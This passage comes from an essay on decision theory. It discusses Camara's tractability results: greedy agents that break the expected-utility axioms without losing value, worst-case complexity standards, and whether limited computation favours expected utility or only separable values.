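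A simple greedy method avoids this. The agent takes the decisions in order and picks the option that adds most to what it has already chosen, without considering later decisions. It first takes the shared ticket, which adds 0.02. A second shared ticket would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, while a separate one adds 0.01, so the agent takes separate tickets from then on and reaches 0.99. Camara proves that this method achieves at least half of the best possible value if extra income never hurts and has diminishing returns.

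The greedy agent violates expected utility theory because its earlier decisions take absolute priority over later ones, which no continuous utility function can represent. An agent can do better by computing both the greedy and separate answers and picking the one with the higher expected value. This agent never does worse than one that decides separately, but no single utility function represents its choices across all menus.

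Such an agent still cares about expected utility. It uses the expected square root of its income at every step, and only its pattern of choices fails to fit the theory. Camara's result therefore doesn't support rank-dependent utility or judging by the worst case. It means that an observer who sees an agent break the axioms can't infer that the agent would do better by obeying them.

The theorems concern how computing time grows with the size of the problem. They place no limit on any particular menu, because an algorithm can memorise the best choices for a finite number of menus. They also concern worst cases. Camara defends this standard in *Tractable Choice* by imagining a method that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A busy agent might sensibly give up after a minute and pick something reasonable, but the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice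 every time. Camara therefore thinks the definition of rationality needs changing, not the definition of tractability.

The results also depend on the presence of risk. As Camara notes, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman showed in 2011 that if any utility function explains a finite record of a shopper's purchases, a tractable one explains it too. Computational limits then have no observable effect on what the shopper buys.

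### Which way cost pushes

Camara's theorems derive separability from expected utility, but step 5 needs the reverse. Limited compute isn't enough to derive expected utility from separability, because methods other than averaging can also combine uncertain entries in a cache like Wentworth's with little compute.

Limited computation favours values that an agent can build up from a few stored numbers. If the agent works backward in a single pass, these values must be at least weakly separable across chance events, meaning that improving one branch never makes the whole plan worse. Recursive utility and separate probability sets both satisfy this condition without being expected utility.

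The pressure to maximise expected utility comes from the need for consistent answers rather than the need to save computation. Only something very close to expected utility lets an agent work backward through chance events in any order and always get the same answer. That may be a good reason for a designer to choose it, particularly if the designer doesn't know which decision trees the agent will face. But an agent can avoid sure losses without it if the agent faces its events in a known order, or has enough computing time for twenty passes through the tree instead of one. If an agent already maximises expected utility but its goals interact heavily, the computation required gives it a reason to simplify those goals or to stop obeying the axioms exactly.
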